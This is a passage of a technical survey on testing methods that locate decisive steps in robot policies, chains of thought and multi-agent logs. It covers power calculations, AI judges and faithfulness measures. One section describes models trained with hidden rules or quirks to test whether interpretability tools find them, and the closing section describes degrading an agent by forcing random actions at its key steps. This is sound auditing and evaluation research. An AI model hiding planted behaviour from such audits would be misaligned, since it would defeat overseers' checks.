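Experimenters can avoid some of these difficulties by testing a method where they already know the decisive states. They can build a decisive state into the environment, for example by putting a stairwell at step 4 and making every other step harmless. They can also create one through the policy's training, for example by never letting a robot practise in the right-hand corridor. The second test is harder because nobody could identify its decisive state, step 2, by studying the floor plan.

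A good set of planted cases should include distractions, such as an arrival that looks dramatic but involves no real choice. It should also include a building with no decisive steps, where the method should give every step about the same score. *AllotNet* (2026), which tests a model of moral judgement on artificial people with known preferences, compares writing the answer key first to blind analysis, which keeps researchers from steering towards the result they expect. It also notes that planted structure can be provably impossible to recover. For instance, the policy never errs at steps 4 and 8, so a method that uses only recordings of the robot's normal runs would miss those steps, however well it analysed the recordings.

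Some researchers use human judgement as the ground truth. Liu and colleagues labelled the critical states of a simple environment by intuition and showed that their Deep State Identifier gave those states high scores. They acknowledge that no such ground truth exists for more complex environments. Even in a simple environment, someone has to override the policy to confirm the labels.

Success on planted cases may not carry over to a real policy. The best evidence comes from language models. Researchers train "model organisms" with a known quirk, then check whether interpretability tools can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models with quirks such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The tools' success still varied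 greatly with the training method. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's ordinary training data, which is closer to how real quirks arise, than when they added them afterwards. Testing on crudely planted cases can therefore make a method look better than it is.

Planting can also make a method look worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. The training had reduced the models' chat quality to 86% of the original model's. When Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained them by a gentler method, the models that regained the most general ability tended to have rules that became easier to find with one of the nine tools tested. This is a correlation, and it was not clear for the other eight tools, but it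 suggests that damage from planting can make the planted rule harder to find.

For a policy, this means planting a defect the way a real one might arise. Leaving the right-hand corridor out of training is more realistic than adding a rule that makes the robot spin around whenever it enters that corridor. The experimenter should then check that the robot still drives normally elsewhere, and override each step to confirm that the planted one is decisive. Even then, a method that finds the stairwell among ten steps may miss it among ten thousand, so failing the test is more informative than passing it, provided the method had enough information to pass.

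### How many runs?

To compare two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of runs needed for each is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting a real difference. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs.

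| Comparison | Difference (points) | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with policy in control (90%) and step 4 overridden (45%) | 45 | 14 |
| Robot with step 8 overridden (60%) and step 4 overridden (45%) | 15 | 171 |
| Success rates of 60% and 50% | 10 | 385 |
| Second robot with the first robot's top two overridden (30%) and its own (22.5%) | 7.5 | 537 |
| Sumo-Human failures with no override (65%) and random states overridden (68%) | 3 | 3,882 |

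The last row uses results from Jiang and colleagues, whose comparison with their selected states (68% against 88%) would need only 64 matches per condition. It usually takes few runs to show that a ranking beats doing nothing, but it can take hundreds to show that it beats another good ranking.

With 50 runs each, the difference between success rates of 60% and 50% has a standard error of about 10 points, so an experimenter would have roughly a one-in-six chance of detecting it. If the observed difference were exactly 10 points, the 95% confidence interval would extend from −9 to 29 points, which is compatible with no effect and with a very large one. With 385 runs each, it would extend from 3 to 17. Intervals are especially useful for null results, because "no significant difference" could mean that the effect is tiny or that the experiment had too few runs to detect a larger one. The usual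 formula is unreliable near 0% or 100%. It gives 50 successes in 50 runs an interval of zero width, whereas the Wilson interval, which Shah uses, extends from 93% to 100%.

Repeating one recorded episode 500 times gives a precise answer about that episode only. To make a claim about the policy in general, the experimenter should spread the runs over many episodes and calculate the uncertainty from the variation between episodes.

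### Using the same luck twice

Pairing runs can greatly reduce the number needed. The experimenter runs each episode with and without the override, using the same random seed (the number that determines the simulator's random events), so that the floor is equally slippery both times. If the experimenter overrides the harmless step 2, both runs in every pair have the same outcome, and the measured effect is exactly zero. With 50 unpaired runs per condition, the measured effect would have a standard error of 6 percentage points.

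Pairing removes only the luck that the two runs share. In the comparison between steps 4 and 8, most of the luck comes from the random replacement actions, so pairing cuts the required runs only from 171 to about 150. The experimenter can reduce that luck by trying every available action equally often. The floor, the policy and the replacement actions should have separate sequences of random numbers. Otherwise, one extra random action can change every later event in the simulator.

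The analysis has to compare outcomes within each pair. Suppose that in 20 of 100 pairs, the delivery fails only when ranking A's states are overridden, and in 8 it fails only when B's are. The other 72 pairs don't favour either ranking. If A and B were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur about 3.6% of the time.

### How many trained agents?

Testing a claim about one particular robot requires many runs of that robot. To show that a ranking method works, researchers need several independently trained policies, because training the same agent twice can give very different results. If the method itself involves random training, they also need to repeat that training.

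A few training runs can suggest a difference where none exists. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten training runs of a simulated running robot that differed only in random seed. When the runs were split into two groups of five, a standard test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, got a p-value of 0.031 when they compared an algorithm with itself, again with five seeds each. Small samples can also hide real differences. In another of their comparisons, the chance of missing a difference as large as the one they observed would have been 51% with five seeds and 19% with ten.

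One recommendation is to use Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to vary by different amounts, and to run at least 20 seeds in a pilot study to estimate that variation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning for already-trained models, reports that if the standard deviation between seeds is 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99. Few tests of state rankings use close to this many seeds, so small differences between methods deserve little trust.

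### Testing many states

If an experimenter tests 200 unimportant states separately at the 5% level, about ten will look important by chance. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They found "active" spots in its brain because they had not corrected for the number of places they tested.

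For multiple comparisons, Colas and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 200 states, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.00025, and detecting the difference between 60% and 50% takes about 1,000 runs per condition instead of 385. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the states that pass, which is often enough for a list that an engineer will check anyway.

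Using the same runs to pick the most damaging state and to measure its effect exaggerates the effect. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time, none of 200 states affects its success, and each state is tested with 50 runs. The state with the unluckiest runs will usually seem to lower the success rate by at least 12 points, but new runs would show no such drop. Researchers should therefore choose states and adjust their method on one set of episodes, then test the final ranking on a separate set.

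Testing a single prediction about the whole ranking avoids most of these problems. If the ranking is right, overriding the policy should do less damage the further down the ranking it is done. For a 200-step episode, the experimenter can divide the ranking into ten bands of 20 steps and override one band at a time. Score drops of 30, 12, 5 and 1 points in the first four bands, and none in the rest, would support the ranking. A drop of 25 points in the ninth band would mean that the method had ranked important steps too low, even if overriding the top 20 steps also caused a large drop.

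For short episodes, the experimenter can override one step at a time and calculate the correlation between the steps' ranks and their effects. Even a perfect ranking of the robot's steps has a rank correlation of only 0.70, because it has to order the eight harmless steps even though their effects are equal. The right comparison is therefore with shuffled rankings, of which only 1 in 90 would do this well, since step 4 has to come first and step 8 second. Backups such as the two battery chargers can still make this test fail.

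### The protocol for the ten-step robot

Suppose a method ranks the first robot's steps in the order 4, 8, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6, 5, 2, 1. A full test could go as follows:

1. Before running anything, write down the claim: random actions at the top two steps will lower the delivery rate more than random actions at other pairs of steps. Also decide the smallest drop worth detecting, say 15 points.
2. Try the method on planted cases. Move the stairwell to step 6 and check that step 6 rises to the top, then remove both dangers and check that the scores level out.
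3. Randomise the robot's weights and rank the steps again. If the order stays the same, check whether the building itself explains it.
4. Choose 200 new seeds that the method has never used, and run the robot on them without any override. It should succeed about 90% of the time.
5. Using the same seeds, override each step alone. With ten tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005, and 165 runs per step are enough to detect a 15-point drop.
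6. Override all 45 pairs of steps. These include the method's top two, the last two steps as a position control, and the second robot's top two.
7. Run the retention test by keeping only steps 4 and 8, then none.
8. Report every result with its confidence interval, including the ones that went against the ranking.

This takes 11,600 runs after step 3, which is easy in a fast simulator. For a longer episode, 99 random sets of steps can replace the 45 pairs. The table shows the expected results of the main deletion tests, with 95% margins of error, if the experimenter tests the same ranking on both robots.

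| | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in control throughout | 90% ± 4 | 90% ± 4 |
| Steps 4 and 8 overridden | 30% ± 6 | 30% ± 6 |
| Steps 9 and 10 overridden | 90% ± 4 | 90% ± 4 |
| Steps 2 and 4 overridden | 45% ± 7 | 22.5% ± 6 |
| Only step 2 overridden | 90% ± 4 | 45% ± 7 |
| Pairs at least as damaging as steps 4 and 8, counting that pair | 1 of 45 | 3 of 45 |

The ranking passes for the first robot. For the second, it would also pass if the experimenter compared its top two steps only with normal driving or with the end of the episode. Comparing them with all pairs gives a p-value of 3/45, or 0.067, just short of significance. The single-step tests show the problem most clearly, because step 2 is ninth in the ranking but lowers success by 45 points. An engineer who moved step 2 to the top would have to test the new ranking on fresh seeds, since the old runs had suggested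 the change.

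## Can people or AI judges spot the decisive steps in a language model's work?

Testing the ten-step robot properly takes more than 11,000 runs. Language models seem to offer a shortcut, because they write out their steps in ordinary language that anyone can read. Researchers already ask other models, called AI judges, to read these records and point out the key steps or the mistakes. This takes much less work than running tests, but the only way to check the judges' answers is to measure which steps mattered and compare.

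### A chain of thought as an episode

Many language models reason in writing before they answer. This *chain of thought* is a series of steps, each usually about a paragraph long. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, treat it as a reinforcement-learning episode:

- The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far.
- The action is the next step.
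- The policy is the model, which chooses its words partly at random and so can continue the same text in many ways.
- The reward is 1 or 0 and comes with the final answer.

The reward can be 1 when the model's answer is correct, or 1 when it matches the model's original answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Du and colleagues mostly use the second version because they want to know what led the model to its original answer.

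They define a step's importance as its advantage, $Q - V$. Here $V$ is the chance that the model reaches its original answer when it continues from just before the step, and $Q$ is the chance when it continues from just after. Importance is thus the change in the forecast when the model writes the step. This definition would have misled us about the robot, because its forecast also changed when it was lucky on the slippery floor. But in a chain of thought without tools, the only luck is in what the model writes.

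In one attempt at a competition geometry problem, the model stopped twice to question its own work. It first wondered whether it had set up the problem wrongly, which did not change the chance that it would reach its final answer. It later wondered whether it had given point A the wrong coordinates, which uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. Du and colleagues think the text alone doesn't show which step mattered more. The second doubt is more specific, but many specific doubts lead nowhere.

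Advantage compares a step with a fresh draw from the policy, so it is close to zero for any step the model would nearly always write. Du and colleagues give the example of a model working out a logical expression. A step can be logically necessary and still have zero advantage if the model would get the answer right from any point. Similarly, the less reliable robot takes the stairwell only one time in ten. Its chance of success is 81% before step 4 and 90% after the safe choice, so the safe choice has an advantage of only 0.09, even though taking the stairwell would have ended the delivery.

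Dividing the advantage by the probability of choosing something else gives the difference between the chosen step and its alternatives. For the robot, that is 0.09/0.1 = 0.9. Du and colleagues prove this formula but don't use it, because it is hard to decide when two differently worded steps count as the same.

### Finding the jumps

Du and colleagues took 180 problems from six mathematics benchmarks and collected ten responses to each from three small versions of Qwen3, an open model. They had the model continue 50 times from each point between steps and counted how often it reached its original answer.

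With fifty continuations per step, comparing one step with the next can reliably detect only changes of about 28 percentage points or more in the worst case. Detecting a 10-point change would take about 392 per step. Testing hundreds of steps one by one would also produce many false alarms. Du and colleagues instead used changepoint detection, which divides a series into level stretches separated by jumps. A stretch of 25 steps contains 1,250 continuations, enough to detect a 10-point jump.

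They call a step *consequential* if the jump there is larger than 0.1 with at least 95% probability and the method can locate it at that single step. Of the 17,310 jumps detected, 10,061 met the size requirement, and 7,563 of those could also be located at a single step.

To check the method, they split the continuations into two halves and looked for consequential steps in one half. Between 97% and 99% of these held up in the other half, compared with 10% to 36% of the steps found by comparing neighbours one pair at a time. The labels are therefore reliable but incomplete, since the method found only about half of all 15-point jumps in simulations. It also tends to attribute a gradual change to a single step, which may affect 4% to 13% of responses.

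Consequential steps are rare. They made up about 2% of the steps in the smallest model's responses to the test problems. Some responses have none, even if they look thoughtful. Du and colleagues asked a model whether the writers of 100 personal stories were in the wrong, then repeated the question with a note that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong. With the note, the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. The model still discussed the rights and wrongs of each case at length, but its verdict was usually settled before it started writing.

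### How well AI judges found them

The judges were four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Each received the problem, the correct answer, the full response and one step from it, and rated that step's advantage from −1 to 1. They judged with hindsight, as a person reading a finished record does.

To score a judge, Du and colleagues ranked the steps by its ratings and measured the share of top-ranked steps that were consequential, averaged over different cut-off points. Random ratings score about 0.02, because about 2% of all steps are consequential. Even a perfect judge could not score 1, because labels based on a limited number of continuations are noisy. To estimate the highest realistic score, or noise ceiling, they used half of the continuations to predict labels made from the other half, which scored about 0.6.

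The smallest judge scored 0.021, no better than chance. The best scored 0.065, or 0.080 on a held-out benchmark. When the judges instead estimated the probability of the final answer at each point, and the researchers took the differences between consecutive estimates, even the largest judge did no better than chance.

Du and colleagues then trained the same four models on the measured values. These *critics* did much better, but mainly on responses that ended in a wrong answer.

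| | Wrong final answer | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' score | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Consequential steps among the critics' top 0.5% | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Noise ceiling | 61–62% | 72% |
| The same, on the benchmark kept aside | 55–72% | 18–29% |
| Noise ceiling | 61–62% | 56% |

The ceilings are conservative estimates, so a critic can exceed them. An engineer who inspected only the 0.5% of steps that a critic ranked highest in wrong responses would find that more than half were consequential. In correct responses, the engineer would spend most of the time on steps that made no difference.

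Part of this gap may be spurious, because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to recognise without understanding the reasoning. Du and colleagues also suggest that obvious mistakes are easier to spot than the ideas that lead to a correct answer.

Larger critics were hardly better than small ones, which suggests that the text lacks the information they need, rather than that they lack skill. That would make sense, because a step's advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which the response doesn't show. Similarly, a video of the second robot turning left at step 2 doesn't show what the robot would otherwise have done.

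The largest judges were far smaller than today's leading models, and the untrained judges improved with size, so a stronger judge might close some of the gap. The results show only that fluent, readable reasoning was not enough for these models to spot the decisive steps. Because the study had no human judges, it doesn't show how well people would do.

### Blaming a step in an agent's log

Agents that search the web, run code and pass work to one another leave longer records, and developers usually read these to find out why a task failed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges could do this instead. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 labelled failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. For each failure, the judge must name the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error happened.

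They define a mistake as decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. But three experts chose the labels by reading the logs, without correcting the steps and running the systems again. The reading took them 84 hours in total. Each expert marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain, and they settled these cases by discussion. The labels are therefore untested judgments, and how often they are right is unknown, but the experts' uncertainty suggests that people find this task difficult too.

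GPT-4o was the judge in the main experiment. The table averages its results over two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the task.

| How the judge read the log | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time, stopping at the first error | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choosing the half with the error | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

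The best accuracy at identifying the decisive step was 14.2%, barely above guessing, and a judge that read the whole log at once did worse than guessing. In the longest logs, with around 100 steps, all three approaches had close to 0% accuracy. But over many failures of one system, all three correctly identified the agent most often to blame.

Newer methods do much better. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 50.0% step accuracy and 72.3% agent accuracy on the same task, apparently among the best results so far. Its method first narrows the log to a few candidate steps, keeping enough context to separate the original error from its consequences. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that simply prompting a model to find the error still works poorly.

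### High scores without a diagnosis

A method can score better at locating an agent's failure without being better at diagnosing it. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, applied a position control like the one for state rankings. On their data, a rule that always picks the last step was right between 67% and 96% of the time, though it uses none of the steps' content. On give-up failures, where the agent stopped, none of the methods they tested did better than such a rule. On other data, several published systems clearly outperformed position rules.

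The last-step rule did so well because most labels marked the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end of the run. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs by customer-service agents and checked after each step whether the correct actions could still complete the task. Only 66 of the runs (11%) contained a step that made success impossible, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance. In the rest, the agent stopped while the task was still possible.

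Planted errors have a different weakness, in that a judge can sometimes locate them without understanding the run. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined Who&When Pro, a later benchmark whose creators inserted an error into each run. In one group of 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, was therefore correct 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored between 56% and 59% on the same runs.

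Judges trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but they had learned to detect where the reasoning stopped rather than to find the mistake. When Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error and left the error itself unchanged, the trained judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by no more than 9.

The judge that finds more inserted errors may find fewer of the natural ones, which are the errors a developer needs to understand. In another benchmark, a simple classifier that looked only at the words of the current step found 66% of inserted errors but 20% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48% of inserted errors and 55% of natural ones.

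### Running the task again from the suspect step

A judge's suspicion is easier to trust if someone changes the step and runs the task again. Shah's Causal Agent Replay does this, but it is expensive when there are many steps to try. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, reduce the cost by letting an AI judge choose where to look. The method works as follows:

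1. Collect runs in which the agent failed.
2. At each step, have a stronger model propose five alternative actions.
3. Have a judge score the agent's action and the alternatives from 0 to 1.
4. Keep the steps where the agent's action scores low (below 0.45) and at least one alternative scores high (above 0.65).
5. Put each high-scoring alternative in place of the agent's action, and let the original agent finish the task.
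6. If the agent now succeeds, count the step as a verified critical step.

The researchers used the verified steps to train the agent to prefer the successful alternatives. Its accuracy on 103 research questions rose from 35.9% to 49.5%. They also tried leaving out the judge or the re-run.

| How they chose the training examples | Examples | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and re-run | 671 | 49.5% |
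| Re-run only | 1,967 | 48.5% |
| Judge only | 4,126 | 43.6% |

Only about one in six of the judge's suggestions passed the re-run. Training on all of them gave a less accurate agent than training on only those that passed (43.6% versus 49.5%), but with 103 questions that gap is only about six questions, so it is modest evidence that the re-run improved the training. Leaving out the judge made almost no difference to accuracy, so its main benefit was to reduce the number of examples.

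A successful re-run also doesn't prove that the original action caused the failure. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of succeeding from a certain point whatever it does next. If the experimenters try five alternatives, at least one will succeed 67% of the time, and they will then count the step as critical even though it made no difference. Repeating the original action the same number of times would reveal this. A failed re-run is ambiguous too, because the agent may make an unrelated mistake later.

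### A mistake that makes no difference until someone corrects it

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, include the missing comparison. They asked a model to compare its own failed solutions with a reference solution, find its first mistake and write a corrected step. The problems were 334 competition questions that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts. They then had the model continue from different versions of its solution:

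| What the model continued from | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Its solution up to and including the mistake | 0.071% |
| Its solution up to just before the mistake | 0.073% |
| The same, plus a corrected step written without the reference solution | 0.17% |
| The same, plus a corrected step written with the reference solution | 1.56% |

Removing the mistake barely helped, because the model nearly always failed anyway, so the mistake has an advantage of about zero by Du and colleagues' definition. But replacing it with a good step raised the success rate about 22-fold. Whether the step was decisive therefore depends on whether we compare it with what the model would usually write or with something better.

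Most of the improvement disappeared when the judge didn't have the reference solution. Yang and colleagues discarded corrections that contained the final answer, but a corrected step can still contain a useful idea from the reference. Part of the gain may come from that idea rather than from repairing the right step.

Which steps appear decisive also depends on the kind of correction. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) intervened at every step except the last in 1,864 agent runs. They used four kinds of help, such as a critic's feedback or an action chosen by a stronger model, and let the agent finish each time, for about 82,000 re-runs in total. In tasks that involved operating simulated apps, they ranked the steps of each run separately for each kind of help, by how much it improved the result. These rankings hardly agreed, with correlations between 0.02 and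 0.19.

The agent's own uncertainty was also a poor guide to the decisive steps. It helped predict which runs would fail, but the best of 14 uncertainty measures had a median correlation of only 0.15 with where one kind of help was most useful. Some of this disagreement is probably noise. The researchers did an average of about 11 re-runs per agent run for each kind of help, which suggests that they tried each kind only once per step.

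### When an AI predicts the re-run

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) also looks for steps whose replacement turns a failure into a success. For each step of a failed run, a language model writes three small corrections. If any of them leads to success, the method counts the step as responsible and keeps the successful correction that changes the least. CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (43%).

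However, a "success" is sometimes only an AI's prediction. For programming problems, the method runs the corrected code against tests, but for questions that require web browsing, an AI predicts whether the corrected run would have succeeded. The paper's main text also lists school mathematics problems among the predicted cases, but one part of the appendix describes them as executed.

| Task | Failed runs repaired | How the method checked repairs |
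|---|---|---|
| Programming | 201 of 488 | Running the code |
| School mathematics | 173 of 330 | Prediction, according to the main text |
| Medical browsing | 149 of 335 | Prediction |
| Difficult web questions | 32 of 146 | Prediction |

If the main text is right, nearly two-thirds of the repairs depend on a prediction, so the test partly relies on the plausibility judgments it was supposed to avoid. A corrected search query might fail because the right page doesn't exist or the agent misreads it, even if the query looks certain to work. A predicted repair is an untested hypothesis, like the interpretations of saliency maps that Atrey and colleagues collected.

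Bonagiri and colleagues checked some of the predictions by hand. They reviewed 30 repairs from each browsing benchmark and, excluding unclear cases, judged 91% of the web-question repairs and 86% of the medical ones correct. Eight of the 30 web-question repairs were unclear, so the 20 they judged correct make up 67% of that sample.

The model that writes the corrections also receives the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. When the researchers withheld the answer, the share of successful corrections fell by 21 percentage points for the web questions and by 6 for medical browsing, but rose by 6 for programming. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that browsing tasks allow so many repairs that the model needs the answer as a guide. But the answer may also leak into the corrections and lead the AI that predicts the outcome to rate them as successful. Running the corrected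 searches would show which explanation is right.

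## Why do different tests prefer different rankings?

Rerunning a task gives better evidence than an AI's prediction of what would happen. But there are many ways to rerun an episode, and a developer who tries several on the same two rankings may find that each ranking does better on some of the tests. More runs may not resolve the disagreement, because tests can disagree even when every measurement is exact. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations of a model's prediction in opposite orders.

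### Removing the highlights or keeping only them

Two of the measures they examine are *comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency*, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020 for models that process text. An explanation highlights a set $R$ of the input's features, such as certain words. If $s(x)$ is the model's score for its original prediction, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

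where $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without the highlighted features and $x^{R}$ is the input with only those features. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing what matters should lower the score. It also has low sufficiency, because keeping what matters should preserve the score.

Shanklin and colleagues build a four-feature model that gives the full input a score of 20. They compare three explanations that each highlight two features.

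| Highlighted features | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 15 | 13 |
| 3 and 4 | 19 | 14 |
| 1 and 2 | 14 | 19 |

Highlighting features 2 and 3 gives the best sufficiency, and highlighting 3 and 4 gives the best comprehensiveness. The explanation that highlights 1 and 2 comes last on both but gets a perfect score on *infidelity*. In this example, infidelity measures how well an explanation's importance numbers predict the effect of removing each feature alone. Those effects are 12, 3, 2 and 1, exactly the numbers this explanation gives, but they don't show the effect of removing two features together.

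For a policy, comprehensiveness corresponds to a deletion test and sufficiency to a retention test. Shanklin and colleagues discuss only explanations of single predictions, but the same reversal can happen with state rankings. The delivery robot needs one charge, and its building has chargers at steps 3 and 6. Suppose the building also has a stairwell at step 9. As before, the replacement action at a charger is to drive past it, and the replacement at the stairwell is to choose at random between two actions.

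| Highlighted steps | Success with those steps overridden | Success with only those steps kept |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 (both chargers) | 0% | 45% |
| 3 and 9 (one charger and the stairwell) | 45% | 90% |

The ranking with both chargers does better on the deletion test, and the ranking with one charger and the stairwell does better on the retention test. Which is more useful depends on the job. An engineer worried about a fault that disables the policy at two steps should know about the chargers, while one who wants a simple controller to take over most of the route needs to know that the policy must keep control at one charger and the stairwell.

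The conflict arises partly because each ranking highlights only two steps. A list of all three would get the best possible result on both tests. The tests also agree about useless rankings. If a ranking puts steps 1 and 2 at the top, overriding those steps leaves success at 90%, and keeping only those steps gives 0%. So disagreement between tests is no reason to treat all rankings as equally good.

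### The choices behind a test

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in a common form and find that they differ in three choices:

1. Which comparisons to make, such as removing the highlighted features or adding noise to the others.
2. What counts as a good response, such as a large drop in the score, no drop, or a drop of the predicted size.
3. How to combine the comparisons into one number, such as an average or a correlation.

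Anyone testing a state ranking makes similar choices. Even versions of the fidelity score differ in what they compare. Guo and colleagues override the longest unbroken run of top-ranked steps, while *RICE* overrides the stretch with the highest average importance.

The number of steps overridden can also change the order of the methods. Cheng and colleagues used each of four rankings to select 10%, 20% or 30% of the steps, then made agents act randomly at those steps. The table shows how many percentage points the win rate fell in two of the games.

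| Game and share of steps | EDGE | State value $V$ | Lazy gap | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 10% | 63.0 | 0.4 | 36.2 | 84.9 |
| Pong, 30% | 71.1 | 70.1 | 62.6 | 86.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass, 10% | 2.6 | 14.8 | 28.9 | 35.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass, 20% | 6.9 | 55.1 | 50.6 | 61.7 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass, 30% | 11.7 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 61.9 |

In Pong, ranking by $V$ looks worthless at a 10% share but about as good as EDGE at 30%. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, three methods tie at 30%, probably because the agent loses almost every game at that share and its win rate can't fall much further. Averaging over the three shares would hide both patterns.

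Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, rather than an idea that researchers define in rival ways or a single quantity that their measures estimate with noise. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of highlighted features doesn't specify one. It could mean that the prediction depends on those features, or that they are enough to support it. In their view, the intended use has to determine which claim is meant, so anyone who chooses a measure should justify it by that use.

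They test this on the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which have to state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by their Shapley values, calculated by comparing the applicant with an approved one. The purpose of the notice helps determine which approved applicant to use. The notice should show where the application fell short, so someone who only just qualified is a better comparison than an ideal customer.

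The purpose of a ranking doesn't determine how to score factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Each factor in the pair gets a Shapley value of 2, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice.

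Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone has the opposite weakness. If either factor were enough to trigger the penalty, correcting only one would change nothing, so the notice would omit both. Single-step tests miss the robot's two chargers for the same reason. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which rule lenders should use.

The intended use can therefore narrow the choice of test, but it doesn't always determine it. Researchers should state the use before they see any results, because otherwise they could pick whichever use suits the ranking that scored best.

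### Different measures, different winners

In *XRL-Bench*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) got a similar result when they compared seven explanation methods on agents that play games with numerical inputs. The paper calls its subject "state importance", but the methods rank the features of a single state, such as a spacecraft's speed, rather than the moments in an episode.

Four of the benchmark's five measures concern fidelity. Two replace features with a fixed value, zero in these experiments, and measure how often the agent still chooses the same action. The other two add a little random noise and measure how much the network's output changes. In each pair, one measure changes the important features and the other changes the unimportant ones. The table shows where three of the seven methods placed in Lunar Lander, a simulated moon landing.

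| | Zeroing important features | Zeroing unimportant features | Noise in important features | Noise in unimportant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 1st | 1st | 5th | 5th |
| TabularLIME | 5th | 5th | 1st | 1st |
| DeepSHAP | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd | 3rd |

The fifth measure, stability, shows how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. DeepSHAP scored slightly better on it than the other methods in this game, but did not come first on any of the fidelity measures.

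Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's average results on the noise measures to the unpredictable effects of noise. That may be right, but they invented both TabularSHAP and the two zeroing measures on which it performs best. Zeroing is also problematic because zero can be a meaningful value. In CartPole, for example, zeroing the pole's angle gives the policy a false reading that the pole is upright. Xiong and colleagues also ranked the features both by signed importance and by absolute size, then reported whichever result was better. A user who had to choose one ranking in advance might get worse results.

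### When the method and the test use the same procedure

Xiong and colleagues suggest that TabularLIME did well on the noise measures because both the method and the measures alter the inputs and track the effect on the same action. StateMask has a similar advantage on the fidelity score, since its training and the score both use random actions.

In the building where step 8 is on a curved ramp with an open edge, for example, a method trained with random actions ranks step 4 first, because a random action does more damage at that step. A method trained with "drive straight on" ranks step 8 first. The table shows the success rate when the experimenter overrides the action at each method's top step, so a lower rate is better for the ranking.

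| | Tested with a random action | Tested with driving straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with random actions (step 4 first) | 45% | 90% |
| Trained with driving straight on (step 8 first) | 60% | 0% |

Each method wins the test that matches its training. If users want to know where random actions would do the most damage, a method that learns from random actions ought to win, and winning on new episodes shows that its ranking generalises. But it is circular to cite that win as evidence that the ranking is more faithful in general. A win with a replacement that the method didn't use in training, such as small steering errors, would be better evidence. EDGE learns from recordings of normal play, so its results on the fidelity score don't have this problem.

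### Using a ranking to defeat an agent

Practical uses might provide a more independent test. If a ranking helps someone defeat or improve an agent, the ranking probably contains real information.

To defeat an agent, Guo and colleagues collected 2,000 games it had won and found the 30 most important step numbers across them. They then made the agent act randomly at those steps in 500 further games. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, this lowered the agent's win rate by 35.13 percentage points. When Cheng and colleagues attacked an agent in the same game using EDGE's ranking, its win rate fell by only 2.64 points.

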